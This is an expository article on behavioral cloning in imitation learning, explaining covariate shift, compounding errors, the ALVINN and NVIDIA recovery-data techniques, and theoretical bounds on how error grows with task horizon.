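# Compounding errors and covariate shift in behavioral cloning

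## What is behavioral cloning, and why does a cloned policy leave the situations it was trained on?

Behavioral cloning trains a computer to do a task by copying someone who does it well. While a person drives a car or guides a robot arm, a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a rule that maps readings to actions. This is the most basic form of imitation learning, the family of methods that learn from demonstrations. It is appealing because, as Bagnell (2015) noted in *An Invitation to Imitation*, people can demonstrate tasks such as driving that they find hard to program by hand. The method dates from the 1980s and is still standard. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats it as one of three foundational approaches to imitation with deep networks.

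A cloned policy can match the expert closely on recorded data and still perform badly when it chooses the actions, because its small mistakes lead it into situations that the recordings do not contain.

### Terms and notation

A *state* is the situation at one moment. For a car, it includes the position in the lane, the heading, the speed and the road ahead. (A real system often has only an observation of the state, such as a camera image, but much of the literature calls both "states".) An *action* is what the system does next, such as setting a steering angle. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *expert* is the person or program whose actions the learner copies, and π* is the expert's policy. A *demonstration* is a recording of the expert, stored as pairs of a state and the action the expert took in it. The *horizon*,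 T, is the number of decisions in one run of the task, so a policy that steers ten times a second for one minute has a horizon of 600. A *rollout* is a run in which the learned policy makes all the decisions.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out a convenient notation for the rest. Every policy has a *state distribution*, d_π, which gives how often each state occurs, averaged over the T steps, when that policy is in charge. Taking action a in state s has a cost C(s, a) between 0 and 1. The total cost of a run is then

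J(π) = T · E_{s∼d_π}[C_π(s)]

where C_π(s) is the expected cost of the action that π takes in s. In words, the total cost is the horizon times the average cost per decision, and the average runs over the states that π itself brings about. The learner usually never observes the cost. One common choice sets it to 1 when the action differs from the expert's and to 0 when it agrees, and J(π) then counts the expected number of mistakes in a run.

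Behavioral cloning picks the policy with the smallest average loss on the expert's states:

minimize E_{s∼d_π*}[ℓ(s, π)]

The loss ℓ measures how much the policy disagrees with the expert, for example as the probability that it picks a different action or the squared difference between their steering angles. The chosen policy's loss is the per-step error, ε. Any supervised learning algorithm can train the policy, and the learner never has to act during training.

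### The assumption that fails

In supervised learning, a model with low error on examples held out from training can normally be expected to have low error in use. This expectation rests on the assumption that all examples, in training and in use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution. The assumption is often reasonable for a program that classifies medical scans, because mislabeling one patient's scan does not change the next patient's scan.

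Each output of a steering policy changes the next image it receives, so the states in a rollout depend on one another. They come from the learned policy's state distribution, d_π, while the training states came from the expert's, d_π*. Ross and Bagnell (2010) point out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the learned policy influences the future inputs on which it will be tested. A difference between the inputs seen in training and those seen in use is called *covariate shift*. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call the kind that a policy itself causes "feedback-driven".

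A cloned policy's error rate can be much higher when it drives than on recordings of the human driver it was trained to imitate. Suppose the driver is near the middle of the lane in 99.9% of recorded moments, and the policy errs in 0.5% of centered states and 50% of off-center ones. Its error rate on held-out recordings is about 0.55%. If the policy spends 30% of its time off center when it drives, its error rate there is about 15%. Collecting more held-out data from the same driver would only make the 0.55% estimate more precise.

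Why not minimize the loss on the learner's own states in the first place? That is in fact the goal that Ross and colleagues write down, with d_π in place of d_π*. The trouble is that nobody can compute d_π when the dynamics are complex and unknown. One can only sample it by running the policy, and it changes whenever the policy changes. The optimization problem also becomes non-convex, which means that a search can get stuck in a poor solution, even where the loss itself is convex. Plain cloning ignores the change in distribution and solves the easier problem. (DAgger, an algorithm from the same paper, runs the learner and has the expert label the states it reaches.)

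Inputs can also differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a different road, snow or a new camera. In their survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) distinguish the effect of a robot's actions on its later observations from a separate difficulty, that a skill may fail when the task, the environment or the robot's body changes. Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), gives an example of outside change from ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van. One ALVINN network was trained on a stretch of highway with grass along the left side, and its steering error more than doubled on images with a guardrail there instead.

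If the expert took over the driving, an unfamiliar guardrail would still be in view, but the car would no longer drift to the edge of its lane. This distinguishes shift caused by a new environment from shift caused by the policy's own errors. Recordings from more roads help with the first kind but do little to show how a car gets back to the middle of its lane. The two kinds often occur together, because an unfamiliar object can cause the first steering error and the policy's later errors can then carry the car further off course.

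### How a small error feeds itself

For example, a cloned policy might drive a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) along a straight lane. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.8 m, which leaves 0.85 m on each side when the car is centered.

The loop begins when the policy makes a small steering error that leaves the car pointing half a degree to the right. The error is trivial on its own, and the expert's recordings surely contain similar ones. But the car now moves sideways by about 0.17 m each second, and it will touch the line in about five seconds unless something corrects it. The policy makes ten decisions a second, so it has about fifty chances to steer back.

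Whether the policy steers back toward the center depends on what it has learned about the states the car is passing through. After two seconds the car is 0.35 m off center, and the lane markings have moved in the camera image. Few training images look like this one, so the training loss did little or nothing to constrain the policy's output here. The output depends on how the learned function extrapolates beyond its training data. It may be a correction, but it may equally be "straight ahead", which was correct for most of the training images, or a further turn to the right.

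Suppose the second error brings the heading to one degree. The sideways speed doubles to 0.35 m/s, and the car covers the remaining half meter in under a second and a half. It reaches the line after about 3.4 seconds instead of five, and each image along the way is less like the training images than the one before. A small error leads to a state unlike those in the training data, where the policy's prediction is less reliable, and a larger error follows. Ross and Bagnell proved that, in the worst case, the total cost can grow with the square of the horizon.

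None of these steps is inevitable. A policy that has learned "steer toward the middle" as a general rule will correct itself at 0.35 m much as it does at 0.05 m. But good driving provides little evidence for the rule, because the more carefully an expert drives, the fewer off-center positions the recordings contain. In a test that Pomerleau reports in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, a person steering along a path stayed within 5.7 cm of its center on average, and the highway studies cited there found standard deviations of up to 16.6 cm. Even by the larger figure, a car touching the line in the example is about five standard deviations from the center. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that if the expert always drives near the middle of the road, the model gets no examples of how to recover from a deviation toward the side.

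The feedback loop can also run through the policy's own previous action, which many policies take as an input, often because this makes their behavior smoother. Spencer and colleagues describe a car learning to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so repeating the last action predicts the data very well and gives a low error on held-out recordings. On the road, the policy brakes once by mistake, receives that braking as input, and goes on braking, even if the car hasn't drifted.

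De Haan and colleagues had earlier attributed such latching to causal misidentification, in which the policy picks up the wrong cause of the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues disagree, because the learner in these set-ups observes all the relevant variables. There is therefore no hidden confounder, and plain cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation. They instead attribute the error to limited data or to a class of policies too restricted to contain the expert's, and say that feedback then magnifies it. Their argument is persuasive for fully observed tasks, and they grant that hidden causes would harm the policy even with unlimited data.

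### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Spencer and colleagues credit Dean Pomerleau with first observing this problem. He built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. ALVINN steered the Navlab, a converted Chevrolet van. Its network was tiny by later standards. The version that learned from human drivers took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image as input and had four or five hidden units and 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

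In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) trained the first version of the network on 1,200 computer-generated road scenes rather than on human driving. Each scene was paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the road center a short distance ahead. The scene generator varied the van's position relative to the center, so the training data automatically included off-center views. The network drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus. Pomerleau also discussed later training the network on real images while a person drives. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also have to see how to return to the center after a mistake.

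Pomerleau soon switched to training on real driving, because the artificial scenes took about six hours to generate and more complex roads would have needed impossibly elaborate generators. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes the new scheme, in which a person drove for about five minutes while the network learned to reproduce the steering. This was behavioral cloning, and it had two problems. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the network was never trained on situations that required recovery. A long run of similar images, such as those from a straight stretch at the end of a session, could also make the network forget what it had learned about curves.

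Pomerleau considered solving the first problem by having the driver swerve on purpose, but rejected the idea. Someone would have to switch learning off while the van veered out and on again while it came back, or the network would also learn to veer. Swerving in many different circumstances would also take a long time, and it would be dangerous in traffic.

Software supplied the missing views instead. For each camera image, the program computed 14 more, showing the road from positions 0.25 m apart, seven to the left of the van and seven to the right. A later version, described in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, used random shifts of up to 1.25 m either way and added rotations of up to six degrees. No human had provided steering directions for the new images, so the program computed them. It took the point on the road that the driver was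 heading for, two to three seconds of travel ahead, and found the arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point. If the van would miss that point by a distance d when driven straight ahead for a distance l, the radius of the arc is r = (l² + d²) / 2d. A miss of 1 m at 30 m ahead gives a very gentle turn, with a radius of about 450 m.

Synthetic views can introduce new errors. Shifting an image leaves a strip at one edge that the camera did not capture, and the first method of filling it smeared the painted lane line sideways. The length of the smear happened to indicate the correct steering, so the network learned to rely on it. The network then drove poorly on real images, which have no smear. A more realistic fill cut the average steering error on 100 test images from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

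Pomerleau then compared three networks on 100 meters of bicycle path. The one trained on plain camera images soon drove off the right side. The one trained with shifted and rotated views stayed on the path, but averaged 28.9 cm right of center with a standard deviation of 62.7 cm. The third also trained from a buffer of 200 varied earlier examples, and averaged 2.7 cm from center with a standard deviation of 14.8 cm. Since all three networks processed the same number of images, this is good evidence that the choice of training states matters. It is weaker evidence about recovery, because the transformed views helped with both recovery and forgetting, and Pomerleau blamed the first network's failure on forgetting caused by the long right turn at the end of its training run.

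NVIDIA's engineers later met the same problem with a much larger network and used the same idea. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) warns that a car whose network has not learned to recover will slowly drift off the road. The engineers added cameras to the left and right of the central one to record two off-center views, and computed other shifts and rotations from the nearest camera's image. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) explains that each shifted image was paired with a steering command that would guide the car back to the middle of the lane. Both versions of the technique require knowing how the view changes when the vehicle moves and what a good driver would do from the new position. Simple geometry is enough to estimate both reasonably well on a flat road, but the computed views distort anything that stands up from the ground, such as cars, poles and trees.

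## How fast can errors grow with the length of the task?

In the steering example, an error of half a degree took the car to the edge of its lane within seconds. Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much damage of this kind a cloned policy can do. Suppose that each decision costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the decisions in the expert's own runs. Then

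J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

If each mistake added one unit of cost and didn't affect the rest of the run, the extra cost would be about Tε. The quadratic bound, T²ε, is T times as large. Suppose a one-minute drive involves 600 decisions and we want to guarantee an extra cost of at most 1. An error rate of 1 in 600 would be enough if mistakes didn't affect later decisions, but the quadratic bound requires 1 in 360,000.

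### Where the two factors of T come from

The simplest proof compares two runs. Syed and Schapire's *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification* gives a version of it in terms of rewards, and appeared at about the same time as Ross and Bagnell's paper.

Suppose the expert and the learner start in the same state and meet the same chance events, such as gusts of wind. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same state. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert's in the state the expert has reached at step t. These T probabilities average ε, so they add up to Tε.

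The chance of at least one disagreement during the run is therefore at most Tε. This follows from the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. In a run without any disagreement, the learner and the expert take the same actions in the same states and incur the same cost. In a run with a disagreement, the worst case is that the learner incurs a cost of 1 at every step and the expert incurs none, a difference of T. The learner's expected total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most Tε × T = T²ε.

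One factor of T counts the steps where the learner can make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can affect. The proof assumes nothing about what the learner does after its first disagreement with the expert, so the bound is very general but can be far too pessimistic for a policy that recovers on its own. The expert need not be good at the task, since the bound only concerns the gap between the learner and the expert.

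### A task that one mistake ruins

Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step, and the first mistake spoils that step and every later one, at a cost of 1 each. By step t, the chance that the policy has already made its mistake is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Adding this up over all the steps gives the expected cost:

T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε

For ε = 0.001, the costs are as follows.

| Decisions (T) | Independent mistakes (Tε) | One mistake ruins the rest | Bound (T²ε) |
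|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1,136 | 4,000 |

Going from 100 decisions to 200 doubles the total loss from independent mistakes but nearly quadruples the loss in the ruinous task. The longer run has twice as many chances for the fatal mistake, and twice as much is left to lose when it happens. For short tasks, the loss in the ruinous task is about half the bound, because the mistake comes halfway through on average.

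The quadratic growth eventually stops because a run's total cost cannot exceed T. The bound εT² passes that limit once T exceeds 1/ε, which is 1,000 decisions here, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) writes the bound as the smaller of T and εT². Beyond that length, most runs contain a mistake, and if a mistake ruins the rest of the run, the expected cost eventually grows by nearly 1 with each added decision. The quadratic bound is therefore mainly useful for policies that finish many runs without an error.

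### Two examples that reach quadratic growth

No proof can lower the T²ε bound, for example to the T²ε/2 reached in the ruinous task, because Ross and Bagnell gave a three-state problem in which a cloned policy can reach the full T²ε.

Every run starts in state s0, where one action leads to s1 and the other to s2. The expert always goes to s1 and stays there, so the recordings never contain s2. One possible learner goes from s0 to s2 with probability Tε and copies the expert perfectly in s1. In s2, where it has no data, it keeps repeating an action that leaves it there. The expert would have used the other action to return to s1.

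On the recordings, this learner can disagree with the expert on only one of the T decisions, with probability Tε, so its average error is ε. But when it acts on its own, it has probability Tε of getting all T decisions wrong. If each wrong action has a cost of 1, its expected cost is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy that is 99.9% accurate on held-out data fails completely in one run out of ten. The expected cost is 10, which equals the bound. It is higher than the 4.9 of the ruinous task because the first mistake, if there is one, always happens at the first step and so affects every decision.

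Ross and colleagues give the general formula for the example as J(π) = (1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε. The gap between learner and expert is T²ε when the expert's cost is zero, and somewhat smaller otherwise. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, works through the same problem with a reward of 1 for each step spent in s1. The expert earns T − 1, since the first step is spent in s0, and the learner earns εT(T − 1) less, a difference of 9.9 in the numerical example.

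An earlier example by Kääriäinen (2006) shows that errors can grow quadratically with the length of the task even when no state traps the learner. In this example, a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. During training it receives the correct previous item as input, but in use it has to rely on its own previous prediction.

Vodrahalli (2017), in *Imitation Learning*, describes a game with this structure. In each round the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1 and presses one of two buttons, labeled 0 and 1. The right button in the first round is the one that matches the picture. In later rounds it is the matching button if the previous right answer was 0, and the other button if it was 1. An expert finds this easy. But if a learner that knows the exact rule slips once, it applies the rule to its own wrong answer in the next round, and it keeps answering wrongly until it slips again.

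If the learner slips with probability ε in each round, its answer in round t is wrong whenever the number of slips so far is odd. The probability of that is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2. Summing over the rounds gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of wrong answers:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.001, this comes to about 4.7 wrong answers in 100 rounds and 17.7 in 200. That is almost as bad as the ruinous task, even though a second slip can undo the first. In a very long game, the learner ends up wrong about half the time, no better than guessing at random.

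### Recovery cost and the second bound

The expert in the three-state problem could have left s2 in a single step, which suggests that the cost of a mistake should depend on how hard it is to repair. Ross and colleagues made this precise with a second bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the recovery cost, the most that a single action by the learner can add to the total cost if the expert controls the rest of the run. The added cost is measured against having the expert act from that same state, and the maximum is over all actions and all states the learner can reach.

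The second change is that ε in this bound is the learner's error rate on the states the learner itself visits. Behavioral cloning doesn't measure or minimize this error rate.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. For a task with three decisions, write E for a decision by the expert and L for one by the learner, and consider the sequence EEE, LEE, LLE, LLL. The first is a pure expert run and the last a pure learner run. The total gap between them is the sum of the three gaps between neighbors. In general, if π_{1:t} stands for the policy that follows the learner for t steps and the expert afterward,

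J(π) − J(π*) = Σ [J(π_{1:t}) − J(π_{1:t−1})], summed over t = 1 to T

The two policies in each term of the sum follow the learner for the first t − 1 steps, so they reach step t with the same distribution of states, which is the learner's own. At step t, one takes the learner's action and the other takes the expert's. Both follow the expert from step t + 1 onward. The difference between them is zero if the two actions at step t agree and, by the definition of u, at most u if they disagree. Each term is therefore at most u times the learner's chance of disagreeing with the expert at that step. These chances add up to Tε, so the whole gap is at most uTε.

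When u stays the same as the task gets longer, this growth is linear. The simplest case is a cost that counts disagreements with the expert. There are none after the expert takes over, so u is at most 1. More generally, if the expert can undo any mistake within k steps, u is at most about k. Ross and colleagues show that u also stays bounded without full recovery if the effect of the starting state fades quickly under the expert's behavior, a property known as rapid mixing. For example, if a mistake immediately adds 1 to the cost and its effect shrinks by a fifth at each later step, the total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which never exceeds 5.

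At the other extreme, a first-step mistake that nobody can repair may add a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Then u equals T, and the second bound is again T²ε.

### A lane and a cliff

Suppose a car is on a wide, flat road, and each decision made well off center has a cost of 1. If a good driver needs two seconds to bring the car back and the policy makes ten decisions a second, u is about 20. With an error rate of 0.001 on the learner's own states, the extra cost is at most 20 × 600 × 0.001 = 12 for a one-minute drive and 24 for a two-minute drive. If the same road ran along a mountainside with no barrier, no driver could recover after the car went over the edge, so u would rise to about 600 for the one-minute drive. The bound would then be 360 for one minute, and for two minutes it would exceed the maximum possible cost of 1,200.

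*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) studies this contrast with two small problems, LOOP and CLIFF. LOOP comes from earlier work by Ross and colleagues and has the structure of the three-state problem. In CLIFF, a single wrong action leads to an inescapable state.

The high cost has a different cause in each problem. In the three-state problem, the recovery cost is only 1 when each wrong action costs 1, but the cloned policy's total cost is still T²ε. Its error rate is 0.001 on the states the expert visits and 0.1 on the states it visits itself, because one run in ten consists entirely of wrong actions. Putting 0.1 into the second bound gives 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10, which is the true cost. A learner that had learned how to leave s2 would avoid nearly all of this cost.

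When a learner can fall off a cliff, knowing what the expert would do at the bottom doesn't reduce its loss. Suppose it slips with probability 0.001 at each step along the edge and agrees with the expert perfectly after falling. Its error rate on its own states is slightly below 0.001, but its expected total loss over 100 steps is still 4.9, as in the ruinous task. It can reduce that loss only by slipping less often.

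A cloned policy's error can therefore grow quadratically even on a forgiving task. Swamy and colleagues show why by running the step-by-step replacement in the opposite order, so that the states come from the expert's runs but the learner controls everything that follows. The effect of a wrong action then depends on the loss the learner accumulates afterward, which can be as much as T even when an expert would recover at once. They prove that the worst case for all methods that match the expert only on recorded states grows as εT². Methods that can query the expert about the learner's own states have an upper bound proportional to uεT.

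Spencer and colleagues give one sufficient condition for a clone to benefit from easy recovery, which is that no state is more than C times as common in the learner's runs as in the expert's. The learner's error on its own states is then at most Cε, and substituting this into the second bound gives an extra cost of at most uTCε, which is linear in T if C and u do not grow with T. But C may be huge. In the earlier driving example, the human was off center 0.1% of the time and the policy 30% of the time, so C was 300. In the three-state problem, the expert never visits s2, so C is infinite. Spencer and colleagues speculate that a finite C is fairly common in real applications, but C is less likely to be small when the expert is careful.

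The recovery cost u is the worst case over every action in every state the learner might reach, so one dangerous bend in an hour of easy driving can push u close to T. The proof accounts exactly for the cost of each disagreement until it bounds that cost by u. Using the average cost of the mistakes a policy actually makes would give a much smaller number, but estimating that average requires knowing how costly the consequences are, and an imitator usually doesn't observe costs.

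### Tasks without a fixed length

Many tasks have no natural end, so future rewards are usually discounted. A reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one received now, for some γ slightly below 1. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as the horizon. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps.

Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, prove the corresponding bound. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, the gap in value between the expert and the clone is at most

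2R_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the average distance between the two policies' action probabilities over the expert's states. (For deterministic policies, this is again the rate of disagreement.) In the proof, small differences in action lead to different states, which over time multiplies the discrepancy by up to 1/(1 − γ). Adding up rewards over the effective horizon multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ) again. The factor of 2 appears because rewards may be negative as well as positive. With costs between 0 and 1, the 2 drops out, and the bound for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001 is 10, the same as the undiscounted bound for 100 steps.

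Bagnell recommends reading T as the length of time over which one mistake can have effects, even when the task has an end. Ten hours of driving at ten decisions a second comes to 360,000 decisions. If the effects of any steering error die out within ten seconds, the horizon that matters for compounding is closer to 100 decisions. The total cost then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the trip.

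### From the worst case to a typical task

Both theorems give upper bounds, so the true cost could be 0 even when the bound is 10. Predicting what will happen on a given task requires knowing several things that T and ε don't capture.

One factor is which mistakes the policy makes. The error rate counts a harmless disagreement the same as a fatal one. Syed and Schapire describe an expert who chooses at random between two equally good actions. A learner that always picks the same one will disagree with this expert half the time but lose nothing. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that cannot copy the expert exactly has to interact with the environment to find out which mistakes are especially harmful. The paper is concerned with robots whose sensors or bodies differ from those of the people they imitate, which makes some error unavoidable.

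The growth also depends on how small ε can become. The quadratic term shrinks with the error rate, and *Projected Distillation* (2026) notes that a learner that imitates perfectly suffers no compounding. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning solved common imitation-learning benchmarks well, provided the policy class was broad enough to contain the expert's policy. They concluded that these benchmarks were too easy to reveal the compounding that engineers had met in self-driving cars. In Bagnell's example of a driving game, however, the policy left the road despite a very large training set and held-out errors close to its training errors.

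The way a task is scored matters too. The second factor of T in the first proof is there because a ruined run can cost 1 at every step. If a run simply succeeds or fails, its total cost is at most 1 however long it is, and the same proof shows that cloning adds at most Tε to the chance of failure. The three-state learner fits both descriptions: it fails in 10% of runs of 100 steps, which is Tε, and its expected cost per run is 10, which is T²ε. A robotics paper that reports success rates and a theory paper that adds up costs can therefore describe the same policy and appear to disagree about how fast its errors grow. (Later bounds that measure the fit by log loss, a penalty on giving low probability to the expert's action, also grow more slowly under some added assumptions.)

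Counting right and wrong actions does not suit every task either. A predicted steering angle will almost never match the driver's exactly, so ε would be close to 1 by this count and the bound would be useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if errors are measured by size instead, they can grow exponentially with T on some tasks.

Recent experiments suggest that whether compounding is noticeable can depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) investigated why robot policies often do better when they carry out several actions before taking a new observation, which others had explained as a defense against compounding errors. When the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current state, compounding significantly affected the best number of actions only in the smallest data set, which had 100 demonstrations.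 One would expect this if more data lowers ε and covers more of the states near the expert's path, but the result comes from one experimental setting and is little evidence about tasks with a cliff.

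## Is quadratic growth unavoidable without further help from the expert?

The T²ε bound takes the error rate ε as given. It doesn't specify how small cloning can make ε with a given number of demonstrations, and accounting for this can cancel one of the two factors of T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the gap between expert and clone need only grow linearly under three conditions. The expert must be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. The learner must use the same policy at every time step, and its class of policies must contain the expert's policy (realizability).

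Their bound uses rewards instead of costs, so J now stands for the expected total reward of a run. R is the range of that total, Π is the class of policies the learner can choose from, |Π| is the number of policies in it, and n is the number of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy π̂ satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

If |Π| doesn't depend on T, the bound depends on the horizon only through R. For a task that either succeeds or fails, R is 1. When each decision can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the bound is linear in T.

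### Counting whole runs

The argument is shortest for a class of deterministic policies. Suppose a policy would disagree with the expert at least once in 1% of the expert's runs. The chance that n demonstrations include none of those runs is 0.99^n, which is about 4 in 100 million for n = 1,700. If the class contains a million policies, then by the union bound the chance that at least one policy this bad fits every demonstration is at most about 4%. A clone that reproduces all 1,700 demonstrations therefore very probably departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of runs, and the loss from each departure is at most R.

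This calculation doesn't depend on the length of a run. A longer run gives a bad policy more chances to disagree with the expert, but longer demonstrations also provide more chances to rule that policy out. If each decision is worth up to 1, the expected loss is at most 6 on a drive of 600 decisions and 12 on a drive of 1,200. The older analysis bounded the error per decision by about log|Π|/n, then multiplied by both T and R. For the 600-decision drive, that analysis would require 600 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

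Neural networks usually output probabilities, so they rarely fit the demonstrations perfectly. Foster and colleagues therefore analyzed cloning with *log loss*, −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy gives a low probability to the expert's action. Summed over a run, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would have matched the expert at every step, so minimizing it selects the policy that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. Standard results on maximum likelihood show that the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's distribution over runs and the expert's, a measure of how far apart they are, is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. If the expert is deterministic, the chance that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once during a run is at most four times this squared distance.

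The last step of the proof deals with covariate shift. The chance of at least one disagreement is the same in the clone's runs as in the expert's, because the two runs coincide until the first disagreement. The error rate per decision can differ between them. In the three-state problem, it depended on whether the clone or the expert was in control, but the clone disagreed with the expert at least once in 10% of runs either way.

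### Why the older bound is still correct

A policy's expected loss can reach T²ε only if the policy makes at most one mistake in each of the expert's runs. Its error rate per decision, ε, is then the fraction of runs with a mistake divided by T. If there are enough demonstrations to hold that fraction at 1%, ε is 0.01/T and T²ε is only 0.01T. An error rate of 1% per decision is also possible with the same data, since one run in a hundred might take place in snow, with the policy wrong from start to finish. The other 99 runs then go well, so the expected loss is again at most 0.01T.

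*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* points out that a clone loses nothing on the three-state problem after a single demonstration. That demonstration shows the expert's action in both states the expert visits. The policy that goes the wrong way one time in ten has a low error rate, but it would give 100 demonstrations a probability of 0.9^100, about 0.00003, while the expert's policy gives them a probability of 1. Minimizing the log loss would therefore never select that policy when the expert's is available.

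Counting wrong actions works as well as log loss if the clone reproduces every demonstration. But if training leaves an average error of x per decision, Foster and colleagues show that the gap can be as large as RTx. With log loss, falling short of the best possible value by x leads to a gap of only about Rx. The difference between the two is smaller than it looks, because the log loss is summed over the whole run, so a network that is slightly off at every step accumulates a larger shortfall on a longer task.

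### When each time step has its own policy

The quadratic rate returns if the learner must learn a separate policy for each step. Foster and colleagues give these bounds for deterministic experts, omitting constants. Π_t is the set of policies available for step t.

| Reward | Same parameters at every step | Separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total between 0 and R | R · log\|Π\| / n | T · R · log(max\|Π_t\|) / n |
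| Up to 1 per decision (R = T) | T · log\|Π\| / n | T² · log(max\|Π_t\|) / n |

The extra factor of T comes from the size of the policy class. Ten states and two actions give 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies, so log|Π| is 6.9. A learner that picks a separate policy for each of 100 steps chooses among 2^1,000 combinations, and log|Π| rises to 693. Such a learner can't use the expert's action in a state at step 3 to infer the expert's action in the same state at step 4.

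*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* studies this case for small problems with a finite number of states, |S|. It proves that cloning a deterministic expert has an expected gap of at most order |S|T²/n, and that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. The hardest problems resemble CLIFF in that any wrong action leads to a dead end. After each correct action, the environment draws the next state at random, and some states are so rare that the demonstrations probably miss them. At every step, the learner has about an |S|/n chance of reaching a state where it can only guess.

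Letting the learner query the expert during its own runs doesn't help in these problems, because it can learn nothing useful in the dead end. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which produces an ordinary demonstration. Knowing in advance how the environment responds to each action does help. The paper gives an algorithm that copies the expert in recorded states and elsewhere chooses actions that make its runs resemble a held-back half of the demonstrations. The algorithm's gap is at most of order |S|T^(3/2)/n, and the lower limit for any algorithm with this knowledge is |S|T/n.

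Most practical systems use the same network weights at every step. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) notes that log|Π| is then independent of the horizon. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, log|Π| can still be as high as about 22 million, so the bound taken literally would require tens of millions of demonstrations. Networks usually generalize far better than this bound suggests, so the theorem is more useful for predicting how the gap changes with T than how large it is.

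### Experts who vary their actions

A human driver may pass an obstacle on the left in one run and on the right in the next. A single disagreement with such an expert no longer shows that a policy is wrong. The learner has to estimate probabilities, and the error of an estimated probability shrinks only as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap is then at most of order

√(σ² · log|Π| / n) + R · log(n) · log|Π| / n

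Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect the expected total reward. It is zero if the expert only varies between equally good actions. In that case the faster 1/n rate applies again, apart from a log(n) factor.

At worst, σ² equals R². If a run has one reward at the end, the bound still doesn't depend on T. If each decision can earn up to 1, the bound becomes T·√(log|Π|/n), so the number of demonstrations needed to keep the gap below a fixed amount grows as T². With a deterministic expert, the number needed grows in proportion to T. The dependence on σ² provably cannot be improved in general, even if the learner can ask the expert questions. But growth is linear again if no single action can change the expected total by more than a fixed amount when the expert takes over afterward.

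### Does it help to ask the expert?

The guarantees of DAgger and similar methods are linear in T when mistakes are easy to repair. Plain cloning with log loss now has a linear guarantee even when they are not. Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on this guarantee for every policy class. They constructed a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and a recovery cost of 1, on which any algorithm has an expected gap of at least order T/n.

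For example, suppose nearly all runs start in a familiar state and stay there, but one in n starts and stays in a rare state. After n runs, the learner has about a 37% chance of never having seen the rare state, whether the expert or the learner was in control. If it hasn't seen that state, it has to guess what the expert would do there, and a wrong guess can lead to up to T mistakes in one run out of n.

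Interaction can still help with particular tasks. When each step has its own policy, a version of DAgger has a bound in which the recovery cost replaces R. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second action can repair any mistake in the first. Offline cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the pattern, but an interactive learner can ignore it and learn the repair. In another of their examples, a learner can identify the expert's policy in only a few runs by deliberately visiting a state that the expert never visits. They concede that these examples are somewhat contrived, and they expect interaction to be useful in practice for reasons that existing theory describes poorly.

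### Experiments with runs of different lengths

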